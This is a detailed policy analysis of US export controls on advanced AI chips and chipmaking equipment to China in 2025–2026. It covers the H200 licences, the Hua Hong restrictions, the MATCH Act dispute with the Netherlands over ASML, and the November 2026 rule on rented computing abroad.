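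| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of request |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 percent of roughly 950,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All |
| BYD | 4,000 | All |
| Others | about 607,000 | Not broken down |

Alibaba's figure matches the limit of 75,000 that Reuters' sources described, but Tencent's is double that. Tencent may have held more than one licence, and the data do not separate Nvidia's chips from AMD's.

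The committee stressed that the four named firms, which accounted for 31 percent of the approved chips, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire called this "astonishing". But only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February, quickly withdrew them and listed them again in June. The list does not restrict exports, so the approvals broke no rule, but Commerce was licensing sales to companies while the Pentagon was deciding whether to label them military.

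Deliveries picked up in the autumn. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October. That figure covers the whole Hopper family, not just the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two of Reuters' sources.

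At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. That is nearly seven times the quarter's licensed sales, so Nvidia had probably not recorded revenue from most of them. If the chips passed through the United States, as the January rule requires, someone had already paid a non-refundable tariff on them.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. An analyst quoted there interpreted the move as an attempt to reassure regulators while Congress was examining Nvidia's business in China. The US licences remained valid, so by late November the US government still permitted sales that Nvidia had stopped and the Chinese government had mostly refused.

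### The computing power at stake

Warren and Meeks had asked Commerce for its assessment of how many advanced chips China could make. Without an official answer, a rough comparison has to rely on two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, the US government's 200,000 Ascend chips and SemiAnalysis's 800,000 or so. The calculation multiplies each number of chips by the TPP of one chip, and makes these assumptions:

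- Every approved chip is an H200, with a TPP of 15,800. If all were MI325Xs, the total would be about a third higher.
- Every Huawei chip is a 910C, with a TPP of 12,000. This flatters Huawei, since some of its output consists of weaker models.
- Huawei stands for all Chinese production, which leaves out smaller designers.
- Licensed sales in the autumn quarter consisted of H200s at $27,000 each, or about 89,000 chips.

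| Source of computing power | Chips | Total TPP (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| US approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | 13.9 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 9.5 |
| Licensed sales, August to October 2026 | about 89,000 | 1.4 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, US government estimate | 200,000 | 2.4 |
| Huawei's 2025 output, SemiAnalysis estimate | 800,000 | 9.6 |

In six months the Commerce Department approved H200 exports to China with between 1.4 and 5.8 times as much computing power as Huawei produced in a year. The lower ratio uses a SemiAnalysis figure that includes chips made with dies Huawei had obtained from TSMC, so it overstates what Chinese fabs can produce. Even at that ratio, full delivery would have more than doubled the supply that the equipment controls were limiting. The gap would be wider if the comparison included memory and software, since the H200 is ahead on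 both.

The amount that arrived was much smaller, but by October it was no longer trivial. One quarter's licensed sales equaled more than half of Huawei's annual output by the government's estimate, or about 15 percent by SemiAnalysis's.

This supports the critics' predictions about the licences but weakens their claims about the actual effects. The supporters' case is no stronger, because Beijing chose how many chips came in and what companies could use them for, so the sales had little chance to deepen China's dependence on American chips or take orders from Huawei. The tariff raised at most $600 million for the quarter (25 percent of $2.4 billion), compared with the $5.9 billion it would have raised on all 879,000 chips. The best defence of the policy is that it did little harm because China declined the offer, but American officials had not planned on that and could not count on it lasting.

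### How BIS cleared the buyers

One of three sets of reports in November 2026 about how the licences came about concerned their terms. According to a Semafor report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told more than a dozen officials on a call in January that he had been in a meeting with Trump about the sales and that "He wants this to go fast". Officials wanted sellers to identify the buyers' cloud customers before shipping any chips, and to vet every order above a few thousand chips. Teter called the first demand a deal-killer, and Nvidia pushed to raise the vetting threshold to tens of thousands. BIS replied that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies and that four departments sign off on the final text. That is true of ordinary licensing, but most applicants can't cite a meeting with the President.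 BIS does not publish licence conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how much Nvidia won.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to expedite H200 approvals. Two of them also said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Those departments could have appealed, but they had little hope of success because the President had announced the policy himself.

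A New York Times investigation of the buyers, reprinted in The Business Times as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*, began with New Matrix, a company about 17 months old that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. Its listed address in Beijing was an unfinished office with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had no record of the company. Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List since 2024.

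Maginfra, another approved assembler, also had a deserted office. Analysts believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. The two companies share staff and patents. Two more licensed companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had corporate ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

The reported ties show a weakness in the January rule. Its checks on security and customer screening focus mainly on the final recipient, but New Matrix and Maginfra handle the chips before they get there. The suspended Affiliates Rule might not have covered the two companies either, because most of the reported ties are through shared people, patents and investors, not majority ownership. The ties do not prove that a licensed chip reached a listed company.

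Commerce defended its record in general terms, telling reporters that H200 licensing follows the January rule, which adds significant national security requirements. BIS told the Times that it examines every application thoroughly, and Nvidia said the sales support American jobs, according to The Insider's Russian-language summary, *NYT*. BIS refused three-quarters of the chips requested in the first six months, which is evidence that it was not simply approving everything. By November about two dozen firms had licences, and the refusals are little evidence of how well BIS checked them.

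### Which American companies wanted the sales

Nvidia and AMD had the most to gain. Huang estimated that Chinese AI demand would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Companies that buy chips had different interests, because each chip sent to China might otherwise have gone to them, and the Chinese buyer might be a competitor.

The two sides had already fought over the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. The act's leading supporters were Jim Banks, a Republican, and Warren. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to give American customers first refusal before selling to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, supported it, as did the AI developer Anthropic. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, and that the act would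 restrict competition around the world. The White House urged Congress to reject the act, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December, at about the time Trump announced the H200 sales.

BIS then included a similar protection for American buyers in the January rule, which requires sellers to certify that exports will not delay American orders. Weakening the act would have required Congress to amend it, whereas BIS can change the rule's conditions without asking for comments. BIS also relies on the seller's own certificate. The rule allows one chip to be sold to China for every two sold in the United States, which gives Nvidia another reason to keep its American customers supplied.

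Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cloud companies were short of chips and would have gained from priority access. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would have used the H200s, and also argues against the sales on security grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia's claim that it had enough chips for everyone served its interest in selling to China, but the Institute for Progress and other advocates of controls had not shown that sales to China delayed any particular American order.

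American toolmakers were in the weakest position. They earn no Chinese revenue from chip sales, and the policy works for Nvidia only if Huawei's suppliers cannot buy the machines that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA want to sell them.

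## 2026: tighter limits on chipmaking tools and the dispute with allies

In the spring of 2026, while the Commerce Department was approving H200 licences, it also restricted equipment shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, which was preparing to make processors for Huawei. In the week of 20 April, it ordered at least a handful of equipment companies to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. Reuters' sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the companies that received the order.

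### The Hua Hong letters

One of the plants is Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali Microelectronics, the group's contract chipmaking business, lists it as a 28/22nm plant. The other, called 8a, does not appear on Huali's website, and Reuters' sources think it is still under construction. US officials suspected that both might make China's most advanced chips. Reuters had reported in March that Huali was developing a 7nm process at Fab 6 with help from Huawei-backed SiCarrier, and wanted to produce a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC, which was then the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips.

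A 28nm plant does not count as advanced under the end-use rule, so a toolmaker that did not know of the 7nm work could have supplied Fab 6 in good faith. The letters ended that uncertainty for the companies that received them.

McGuire called the letters "an overdue and welcome first step" but argued that they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The December 2024 rule had blocked such shipments only if the tools were among the most advanced or the buyer was one of 16 marked companies, so other plants might still get less advanced equipment from an American company's foreign factory. BIS did not publish the letters, so outsiders cannot tell whether they cover these shipments.

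BIS had also sent letters restricting chip-design software in 2025, and withdrew them within six weeks. In 2022 it sent letters to Nvidia, AMD and the three toolmakers and later turned the restrictions into rules for all companies. Under Trump it has not always done so. The Hua Hong letters went out a few weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi in Beijing, so trade diplomacy does not explain them well. They are better evidence of a technical aim than most of the 2025 tool measures.

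One of Reuters' sources thought American suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales. Hua Hong might replace their machines with foreign or Chinese ones. The letters also did not cover the Dutch lithography machines that a 7nm process without EUV depends on.

### Printing a 7nm chip with older machines

A node name such as 7nm is only a label. A lithography machine's limit is how close together it can print two lines. An immersion machine shines 193nm light through a thin layer of purified water, and in one exposure it can print lines roughly 80nm apart, measured from centre to centre. The densest wiring on a 7nm chip needs lines about 40nm apart. A fab can get there by splitting the pattern in two:

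1. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and prints every second line, 80nm apart.
2. It etches those lines into a hard layer underneath and strips off the film.
3. It coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern by 40nm and prints the missing lines.
4. It etches a second time, and the hard layer now holds all the lines, 40nm apart, as a stencil for the layer below.

Three or four exposures can produce even finer patterns. Each exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, because a line that lands too close to its neighbour can cause a short circuit. Fabs can also double the number of lines by depositing a film on the sides of each line and etching away the original, so the best deposition and etching tools matter as much here as the lithography machine.

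In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many machine-hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A 7nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV a fab must print the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times.

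The extra steps also create more chances for defects. Industry insiders estimate that this method has a yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) of about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times in December 2026. At the same price per wafer, this doubles the cost of each working chip. Costs rise further at the next node, 5nm. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told The Economist that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

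### China's machines and what they could print

The Economist cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The article gives no method for the figure, but it is roughly consistent with reported spending. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, says Chinese firms bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres value the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each. At those prices, $13 billion would buy about 165 to 235 machines, and the estimate implies that the fleet grew by at least 170.

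Fedasiuk and Torres, like McGuire, count 90 machines shipped to China, out of the 129 that ASML shipped worldwide. They estimate that a machine handling 275 wafers an hour, running nonstop, makes about 2.4 million exposures a year, so 90 machines could make about 216 million. They conclude that this could support several million 7nm-class wafers a year.

That is a ceiling, and a generous one. If a wafer needs 80 steps and the fab prints twelve of them four times, it goes through 116 exposures, and 216 million exposures are enough for about 1.9 million wafers. Fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper machines, which would raise the figure, but real machines stop for maintenance and most of China's make older chips. For a judgement about AI, it is more useful to ask how many machines Huawei needs. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million processor dies:

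- A die the size of the H100's (814 square millimetres) fits about 63 times on a standard 300mm wafer.
- At a yield of 40 percent, about 25 of the 63 work.
- Huawei would then need 64,000 wafers a year, or about 5,300 a month.
- At 116 exposures each, those wafers need 7.4 million exposures, which three machines could make at the ceiling rate.

If the yield were only 20 percent and the machines ran half the time, Huawei would need about 12 machines. Fedasiuk and Torres's claim that China's fleet can "almost certainly" print the 1.6 million dies is therefore well supported, even though their method is rough. Fab 6 matters because 3,000 wafers a month at SMIC's yield would give Huawei about 900,000 working dies a year, though a new process would probably not reach that yield at first.

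It also follows that Huawei's main constraints in 2026 are low yields, the supply of high-bandwidth memory and other kinds of tool, not a shortage of lithography machines. A ban on new lithography machines would limit the growth of Chinese chipmaking over several years but have little effect on next year's AI chips. Cutting off maintenance could act faster, because immersion machines need specialised servicing about every six months, and ASML often does it on site. TrendForce reports an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, that the Chinese fleet would degrade sharply within a year without this servicing.

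### What the MATCH Act would require

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026 with support from both parties, and senators introduced a companion bill. The first version, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad. Within three weeks, Baumgartner replaced it with a narrower text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he offered much the same text for the annual defence bill, as the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

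| | April bill as introduced | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tools named for a country-wide ban | All immersion DUV machines, cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition and others | Immersion DUV machines and the tools under two main control-list entries |
| Chinese sites under the strictest limits | Advanced fabs, and any site ever tied to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker | Advanced fabs, sites of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that the US already restricts, and Chinese toolmakers |
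| Servicing at those sites | Licence needed, applications refused | Licence needed, no policy of refusal |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

Both versions also cover any other tool that China cannot make in volume at comparable quality, and they exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The June text does not name Hua Hong, but it would cover the company's Fab 6 if officials found that the plant makes advanced chips.

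The June text would give the Commerce and State departments 90 days to list the tools and fabs, and they would start talks with the allies immediately. After 120 days they would report to Congress on the talks. By day 240 they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had matched the US controls, or name those that had not. To match them, a country would need a presumption of denial for listed tools going anywhere in China and for any product going to the listed fabs, as well as a licence requirement for servicing. The extension would give the allies up to 300 days, two months longer than the first bill allowed. Chinese buyers could use the time to stockpile, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, and the June text calls for a report on steps to prevent this.

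If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would have to impose its own controls on that country's tools. The Commerce Secretary could end the exemption for the 33 allied countries, restrict the American components inside foreign machines, or treat servicing as dealing in illegally exported goods. McGuire had recommended two of these measures to Congress in November 2025. American parts give Washington leverage over ASML, whose California subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for its machines. The bill would also give the government jurisdiction over any foreign product with more than zero controlled American content, instead of the 25 percent threshold that had left ASML's EUV machine outside US jurisdiction. If an ally later tightened its own rules, Washington could lift the US controls on its exports, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened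 its rules again.

The clause on servicing changed more than once. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), the House text had dropped the policy of refusal by mid-April. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that lawmakers had also agreed to attach a softer version to the defence bill. Under that version, companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban. The June text still defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training as well as repairs.

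The clause's effect would therefore depend on whether BIS licensed routine maintenance, which would keep China's machines running, or refused, which would have the effect the first bill intended. The June text is somewhat unclear about which Congress wants, because it requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", immediately after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. The calculation above suggests that China already has enough machines for its AI chips, so the December change softened the part of the bill that could have hurt Huawei soonest.

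### The case for the bill

Supporters of the MATCH Act point first to the gaps between American and allied rules, especially on servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that servicing in China can bring in as much as 25 percent of an allied company's income. The bill would restrict allied companies too, as American toolmakers have long asked. Years of diplomacy have not closed the gaps. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an informal agreement in January 2023 but never published its terms.

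Fedasiuk and Torres also argue that regulators should control machines by what the machines can do, regardless of what buyers say they will make with them. Regulators would use measurements such as aperture, light wavelength and how accurately one exposure lines up with the next. BIS already regulates AI chips this way, using total processing performance. A country-wide ban on immersion machines follows the same principle but is blunter.

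The bill would also stop a president from trading away the tool limits while the law is in force. According to ChinaTalk, BIS had not substantially updated its chip and tool controls since December 2024. In 2025 the administration gave up or suspended two measures affecting Chinese chipmaking in exchange for rare earths. If the limits were in a statute, American negotiators could tell Beijing that the decision belonged to Congress. The President could still weaken the limits in practice by enforcing the law loosely or approving servicing licences generously.

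### Lost sales and research budgets

ASML declined to comment on the April draft, so others have made most of the commercial case against the bill. The Economist argues that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead of their Chinese rivals. This is reasonable in principle, but ASML's figures make it look less urgent.

ASML expects revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, about 20 percent of it from China, according to *ASML Aktie* on the German investor site AktienCheck. Another AktienCheck article, *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, reports that Bernstein puts the share of revenue at risk at 16 percent if ASML could sell no immersion machines to China, and JPMorgan puts it at about 10 percent. Based on ASML's forecast, those shares come to roughly €7 billion and €4.5 billion a year.

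These are large sums, but ASML is growing fast because chipmakers are building capacity for AI. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was €11.7 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier. That increase of about €4 billion in one quarter is nearly as much as JPMorgan thinks the bill would cost in a year. ASML also expects demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed its planned output, so it could probably sell some of China's production slots to other customers. In 2022, China's share of its revenue was only 14 percent, and nobody suggested then that ASML could not afford its research.

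The objection applies more strongly to other toolmakers. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron earn a larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does, according to The Economist, and Chinese companies compete with them more directly. American toolmakers would be treated the same as their foreign rivals, but they would also lose sales, because the bill would extend US controls to any American tool on the new list.

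### Chinese substitutes and older chips

Critics also expect the bill to speed up China's search for replacements. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The share was 14 percent in 2023, so the rise seems to have quickened, even though Chinese fabs bought record amounts of foreign equipment in 2024. China was therefore already replacing foreign tools without a country-wide ban, and the figures do not show how much a ban would speed this up.

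The effect of a ban would differ by type of tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the level that advanced production requires, so a ban on foreign ones would mostly move orders to Chinese suppliers. China is further behind in lithography. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine from the Chinese firm Yuliangsheng since September 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC does not expect to use it in production before 2027. Analysts at the bank UBS think China will make immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. If they are right, a ban on Dutch machines would have its main effect during roughly the five years the law would last.

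The effect of a ban on servicing is also uncertain, and could be smaller than estimated. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field engineers in China are mostly local staff who would stay in the country if their employers had to stop work, and Chinese fabs could hire them. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in The Economist expects a Chinese company to take over ASML's machines, take them apart and study their data. Parts would be harder to replace than people. An immersion machine's laser wears out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. Chinese makers offer alternatives, but ChinaTalk found that nobody knew how well the fabs would cope. The estimate that the fleet would degrade within a year is best read as what might happen if parts, software and engineers were all cut off at once, which a licensing system would probably not do.

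Supporters of the bill have given their weakest answer to the objection that it would also limit production of older chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs immersion machines to expand that production. Older memory chips also require these machines, and buyers are counting on new Chinese supply to bring down high prices. The bill would not close existing plants, but it would keep them from adding immersion capacity, and its country-wide controls would require a licence to service their current machines. No technical threshold can solve this, because the same machines print both 28nm and 7nm chips. Supporters who consider China's growth in ordinary chips a danger in itself will see this as a benefit, but the bill's stated purpose concerns advanced chips and AI.

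### Who decides what ASML can sell

The Dutch government objects mainly to American jurisdiction over ASML's sales. In November it formally rejected the MATCH Act on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach over those sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven," where ASML has its headquarters.

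The European Commission has joined the Dutch in asking Congress to drop the bill. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export controls and not impose them on one another, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting. European officials took their concerns to the White House, which replied that the bill was Congress's idea. Senator Pete Ricketts, its main Republican sponsor in the Senate, said he would not change it to protect European industry.

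The Netherlands already controls exports of the machines in dispute. Since September 2024, ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. This returned to the Dutch government the authority that the US had claimed over some of these exports in 2023. The dispute is now over how often the Dutch should refuse licences. The Dutch government still decides on each sale itself, and the bill would replace that discretion with a presumption of denial that American officials could monitor.

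Allies have refused to go along before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is imperfect, because the MATCH Act follows years of negotiation and threatens the profits of a few companies, whereas the pipeline concerned Europe's energy supply. ChinaTalk may underrate ASML's importance to the Dutch economy, but it is right that toolmakers would find it hard to defy Washington, because they need American components.

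ASML could also face conflicting laws. In 2026, China adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. IO+ reports that Beijing is expected to retaliate, perhaps by limiting exports of raw materials. According to AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie* (2026), Sjoerdsma has said that he saw no sign of this in his own talks and that Beijing regards the matter as an American one.

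### Dutch machines and American chips

Sjoerdsma has also complained that the United States lets very advanced AI chips go to China while trying to restrict its allies further. Dutch critics point to the H200, which Nvidia could sell to China if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. ASML's expected Chinese revenue of €9 billion in 2026, or a little over €2 billion a quarter, is similar to the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China that Nvidia booked in the last full quarter before it stopped shipping there.

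American officials can reasonably reject the charge of favouritism, because Washington restricts ASML's closest American counterparts, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, more tightly than The Hague restricts ASML. In 2024 ASML sold nearly four times as much equipment to Chinese firms on US restriction lists as the three American companies combined. The bill would hold ASML to limits that American toolmakers already face.

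The best argument for selling the chips while restricting the machines is that a machine goes on making chips for years. An immersion machine costs close to $90 million, about as much as 3,300 H200s at $27,000 each. If a fab had all the other tools it needed, the machine could print about 10,000 7nm wafers a year at half its maximum rate, enough for about 250,000 working dies. On these estimates, selling the machine would be more dangerous than selling chips of equal value.

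This reasoning applies better to China's whole fleet of immersion machines than to one additional machine. Chinese fabs already have far more of these machines than Huawei's target requires, so another would probably be used to print 28nm chips, while 3,300 H200s would add to China's AI computing capacity as soon as they were installed. A government mainly concerned with AI over the next two years would therefore worry more about the H200s.

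The bill's supporters in Congress mostly do not use this argument, because they want to restrict both chips and tools. Conservative groups including American Compass and Heritage Action have asked House leaders to close gaps in both sets of controls, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, summed up the measures attached to the defence bill as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips". That would answer Sjoerdsma directly if the measures did what Warren described. But the companion chip bill targets Blackwell-class chips, one generation above the H200, so the Commerce Department could keep licensing H200s for China even if Congress passed the whole package.

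## May to December 2026: rented computing abroad, the Nvidia scandal and Congress

A Chinese company can use an American AI chip without importing it. It can put chips in its own data centre in another country, or rent time on chips that someone else owns there. BIS dealt with Chinese-owned data centres abroad in October 2023, when it required a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, wherever the company was located. Renting was harder to control because the chips never go to the Chinese customer.

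BIS had for years treated such services as outside its rules. It advised in January 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). As Washington tightened its limits on direct sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres that served Chinese customers, and probably in part to smuggling, though the import figures alone cannot show who used the chips.

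The AI Diffusion Rule's national caps would have restricted this business, but in May 2025 BIS replaced them with guidance that exporters should look closely at data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers who want to get round the chip limits.

### The May guidance on subsidiaries

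The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also raised doubts about the first route. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the company itself was outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

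The 18-month figure is too high. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule less than 17 months before the guidance, and announced only about a year before the guidance that it would not enforce the rule.

A gap in the rules is plausible, though. The AI Diffusion Rule had replaced narrower country requirements with a worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, sellers could reasonably wonder whether the narrower ones still applied. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a "lack of clarity" over which parts of the old system survived, and says that the November 2026 rule restored the earlier country requirements. BIS had meanwhile said that some older controls still applied. The officials were probably right that nobody had meant to let Chinese subsidiaries buy the chips, but the regulations did not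 make this clear.

### What the November rule requires

BIS released its rule on rented computing on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS adds up the TPP of the chips these customers can use at one site or across "linked" sites, which share work as a single system.

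The rule creates duties for both sellers and data centres:

- **Sellers** must collect a data centre's checks on its own customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
- **Data centres** need permission if they start providing this much computing to Chinese companies with chips they already have. Those that were already doing so must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue.

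The requirement also applies when a customer from another country uses the capacity to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by shopping sites and social media, if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that American companies' data centres abroad get no general exemption.

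The ownership checks go further than BIS's treatment of Chinese subsidiaries elsewhere. On 9 November BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which would have made exporters of all kinds trace their customers' listed shareholders. Six days later it told chip sellers to investigate who owned their customers' customers.

A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight says exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except for deals among preapproved companies. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that Commerce may also use import restrictions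 or Entity List designations against countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule also tightened the January 2025 foundry rule. For designers from China, the five newly listed countries and some others, a foundry can no longer clear an advanced processor by confirming its transistor count or relying on an approved packaging company. These designers generally need to be approved or authorised themselves. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption because companies based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised.

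The formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule removed its three groups of countries, its national caps and its control on model weights, but BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. In May 2025 BIS had criticised the Diffusion Rule for putting dozens of countries in a second tier. The new rule singles out far fewer countries, but it is stricter in some ways for Chinese customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), considers the new rule the biggest expansion of advanced-computing controls under the current Trump administration.

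### How much computing 12 million TPP is

An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre passes the threshold when it gives Chinese companies access to 758 of them (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96), or about 95 eight-chip servers. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost about $20 million. Only 334 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips would reach the threshold.

The table compares the threshold with the chips that the Commerce Department approved for direct sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. It treats all the approved chips as H200s, although some were AMD's.

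| | TPP | H200s | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for renting abroad | 12 million | 758 | 1 |
| Yearly licence-free order under the AI Diffusion Rule, per buyer | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | 2.2 |
| Approved for Alibaba | 1.2 billion | 75,000 | 99 |
| Approved for Tencent | 2.4 billion | 150,000 | 198 |
| All approved | 13.9 billion | 879,000 | 1,160 |

Commerce was therefore willing to let Tencent own 150,000 of these chips in China, while a data centre in Malaysia now needs a licence before it gives Chinese customers access to 758 of them. The Malaysian arrangement is easier for the United States to undo, because the chips stay outside China and it can threaten to cut off the operator's future supplies.

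The best defence of the difference is that the rule is aimed at newer chips. Washington does not license Blackwell chips for China, but Chinese companies could rent them abroad. If the aim is to keep China one generation behind, a low threshold for renting Blackwells is consistent with selling H200s. But the rule counts all chips by computing power, so it also restricts rented H200s. BIS could have set a higher limit for the chips it already licenses for China.

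The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could apparently stay under it by renting a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips working together, but much less so for running finished models. The National Law Review notes that the rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

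### Whether renting was ever legal

BIS also argued in the rule's preamble that the 2023 licence requirement for chips "for an entity" based in China had always covered some renting. On this reading, a seller needed a licence if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a foreign data centre's computing remotely. BIS advised anyone who had broken this requirement to report the violation voluntarily.

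The evidence is mostly against BIS here. The 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and BIS had twice advised that providing it was not an export. WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote use. BIS would have had less reason to support the bill if it thought it already had that authority. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued the rule.

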